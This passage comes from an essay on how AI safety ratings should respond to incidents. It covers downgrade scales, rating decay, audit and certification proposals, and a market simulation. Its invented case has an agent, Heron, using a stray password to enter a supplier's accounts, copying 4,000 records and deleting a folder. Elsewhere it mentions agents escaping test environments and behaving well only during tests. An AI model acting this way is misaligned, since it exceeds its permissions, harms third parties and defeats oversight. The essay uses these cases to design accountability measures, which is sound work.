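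The developer then needs a chance to respond. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A rater could send the developer its account of the facts, allow ten working days for a reply, and publish the reply with the decision, but it should not negotiate over the grade.

Any emergency exception to advance notice has to be narrow. The law behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but lets the government delay both for urgent national security needs. Anthropic says Hegseth skipped a step Congress required. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that he notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. A rater of AI developers rarely has a comparable reason for delaying these steps, because it can warn the public with an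 "under review" notice while it waits for the developer's reply.

Severity and responsibility should determine the size of the downgrade. The table below gives one possible scale, in which each step is a third of a letter grade, such as from B to B-.

| Severity | Typical result | Cut if the developer is mainly at fault | Cut if others share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The model exceeded its permissions, but no outsider lost anything | None | None |
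| Moderate | An outsider lost data, money or service but can recover it | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Serious | Somebody was injured or suffered a loss that can't be undone | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| Critical | People died, or many organisations suffered lasting damage | To the lowest grade | 4 steps |

The rater could add two steps for concealment and take one off if the developer promptly disclosed an incident that outsiders had missed.

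The rule must also specify when to lower a model's grade and when to lower its developer's. A fault in how a model behaves should lower that model's grade. The developer's grade should fall only if the developer ignored a warning, broke its safety policy or hid what happened. If the developer withdraws the model, its replacement should inherit the lower grade until it passes the same tests, so that the developer can't escape the downgrade just by renaming the model.

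### How long should an incident count?

A rating that remembers too much gives a developer little reason to improve, while one that forgets quickly tells customers little about its record. Suppose that each year's rating mixes the latest result with the previous rating:

$$S_t = (1-\varphi)\,x_t + \varphi\,S_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is this year's result and $\varphi$ is the weight on the past. An incident that lowers one year's result by 10 points lowers the developer's ratings by the same total over time whatever $\varphi$ is, but $\varphi$ affects the timing. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, the rating is 5 points lower in the first year and 2.5 in the second. If $\varphi$ is 0.9, it is 1 point lower in the first year and 0.9 in the second, and the loss takes decades to fade. A manager who expects to leave after two years therefore faces a loss of 7.5 points if $\varphi$ is 0.5, but 1.9 if it is 0.9.

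That seems to favour basing ratings only on recent results. But one year's result depends partly on luck, so sensible customers would react less to a rating that ignored earlier years.

In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) worked out which rating makes a worker try hardest when pay depends on what employers infer from the rating. The best one is a weighted sum of past results, with two parts that fade at different speeds. It differs from the rating that estimates the worker's ability most accurately, so a rater has to decide whether it mainly wants to inform customers or to motivate developers.

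Their worker cannot remove a fault overnight, as a software update can. For AI, a rater could borrow the idea of two speeds by restoring part of the grade as soon as the developer proves it has fixed the fault, and the rest after a year without a similar incident. This would reward the repair while keeping some pressure on the developer to change whatever habits allowed the fault through. If the developer never repairs the fault, the downgrade should not expire.

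A public rater can't fully control how much weight the past gets, since anyone can look up its old grades.

### What current proposals would do after an incident

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. They recommend that the leading developers meet AAL-2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. The other two levels are not yet feasible.

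These levels measure how sure an auditor can be of its findings, not how safe a company is, so a company could receive a damning report at AAL-2. Besides new reviews after serious incidents, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions, and they want its conclusions to lapse automatically if a key assumption fails. For example, a finding that a developer's test environment was secure would lapse once an agent had escaped from it. Customers would then know not to rely on the finding, but somebody else would have to decide the developer's new grade.

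*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates that each permit one AI system to do one job in one jurisdiction. A certifier scores the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control, and how well its records would support an investigation. The system must reach the threshold on every score, and in critical uses the bottom of each score's margin of error must reach it too.

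Suppose a hospital system scores 92, 88, 85, 83 and 90, each with a margin of 5, and the threshold is 80. The average is almost 88, but the system fails because its score of 83 for human control could be as low as 78. The AI Safety Index averages scores, so the system's strengths would have made up for that weakness.

After a serious incident, the certifier could suspend or revoke the certificate, and hospitals, insurers and regulators would all see the change through the same system. A fault in a hospital's use of a model wouldn't have to stop a warehouse from using it. The certifier could also approve an AI system with conditions, such as a human veto, rather than ban it.

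The proposal is a blueprint, and its scoring needs revision. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but a system passes only if its score is high enough. The scale presumably runs the other way, with 100 for the safest systems.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for independent certification based on what AI systems do in real use. They are mainly concerned that careful developers can't prove they are careful. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought companies with responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

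Because such a certificate would depend on real-world results, an incident would count as direct evidence against it. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want developers of high-stakes systems to show that their products do good. A certifier that weighed benefits against harms might let a popular product keep its certificate after an accident that would have led it to revoke a less useful product's certificate. Judging benefits and harms separately would make an incident's effect easier to see.

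None of these schemes has faced a real incident, so researchers might first test them in a simulation. In October 2026 Dave and colleagues at Stanford published a simulation with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors and the news media. Language models play some of the organisations, while the customers follow fixed rules. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single simulated month, and the developer never fully recovered.

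That is far more than ChatGPT lost in the boycott of early 2026. The figure comes from one run of the simulation, in which customers reacted as the researchers had programmed them to. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Its main experiment was about whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret. It can't yet test downgrades, because a developer's published benchmark score never falls. Researchers could change that rule so that scores drop after incidents, then compare quick and slow ways of restoring them.

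### An invented incident

Suppose Northlight, an imaginary developer, sells an AI agent called Heron, which has a safety rating of B. A freight company asks Heron to find an overdue invoice. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs into the supplier's accounts, copies 4,000 customer records and deletes a folder it takes for duplicates. The supplier restores the folder from a backup and reports the break-in publicly two days later. Northlight confirms the next day that Heron was responsible.

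The trigger is easy to apply because the supplier never gave Heron permission to enter its accounts. The supplier's logs show what happened, and Northlight confirms it. The rater publishes an "under review" notice within the week.

**Attribution** is harder because the freight company had switched on a "full access" setting that Northlight's manual warned against. The rater builds a copy of the two companies' systems and gives Heron the same task 50 times with full access and 50 times with the default setting. Heron uses the stray password in 21 of the full-access runs and 9 of the default runs.

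Northlight replies that the customer's choice more than doubled the risk. The rater could answer that a product that breaks into a stranger's accounts in 18% of runs on its default setting is faulty whatever the customer does. With only 50 runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 31%, but even 10% would be far too high. Reviewers could still reasonably disagree about whether the freight company shares the fault.

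Reviewers also have to judge **severity**. The supplier got its folder back, which makes the incident moderate, but nobody can be sure that the copied records are gone. If those records include bank details, some reviewers would call the loss irreversible and the incident serious.

| Heron's new grade | Northlight mainly at fault | Freight company shares the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | C+ | B- |
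| Serious | C- | C+ |

Because each question has two defensible answers, there are three possible grades, from B- to C-. Reviewers can't use the rule to decide between them, but Northlight and its customers can use it to see exactly what the reviewers disagreed about. To limit favouritism, two reviewers could answer each question separately and a third could settle any differences. The rater could then publish all their reasons.

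Suppose the reviewers conclude that the incident was moderate and mainly Northlight's fault. Heron's rating drops to C+. Northlight gets no credit for its admission because the supplier had already disclosed the incident, and no extra penalty because it hid nothing.

The company's own grade depends on what Northlight knew. If an internal test in January had shown Heron using stray passwords and managers had released Heron anyway, that grade should fall too. A campaign group with only public documents would probably never learn of the test. An auditor could find it, but would have to judge whether the managers had understood the result.

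**The route back** begins when Northlight releases a fix and asks for a retest. The rater starts within ten working days, so that its own backlog doesn't prolong the penalty, and uses new tasks so that Northlight can't have trained Heron on the answers. If Heron's true failure rate is *q*, the chance that it passes *n* independent runs without a failure is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Fifty clean runs would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 6%. To rule out a rate above 2%, the rater needs 149 clean runs. It also has to use its own judgment to decide whether 2% is low enough for an agent that thousands of companies use every day. The rater should also check records from real use, if Northlight will share them, because Heron may behave well only during tests.

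If Heron passes, it regains one step at once and returns to B after a year without a similar incident. Suppose that eight months later it uses a login that a customer left open on a shared computer. Northlight will say that this is unrelated to stray passwords, and the rater will have to decide whether both incidents show the same fault.
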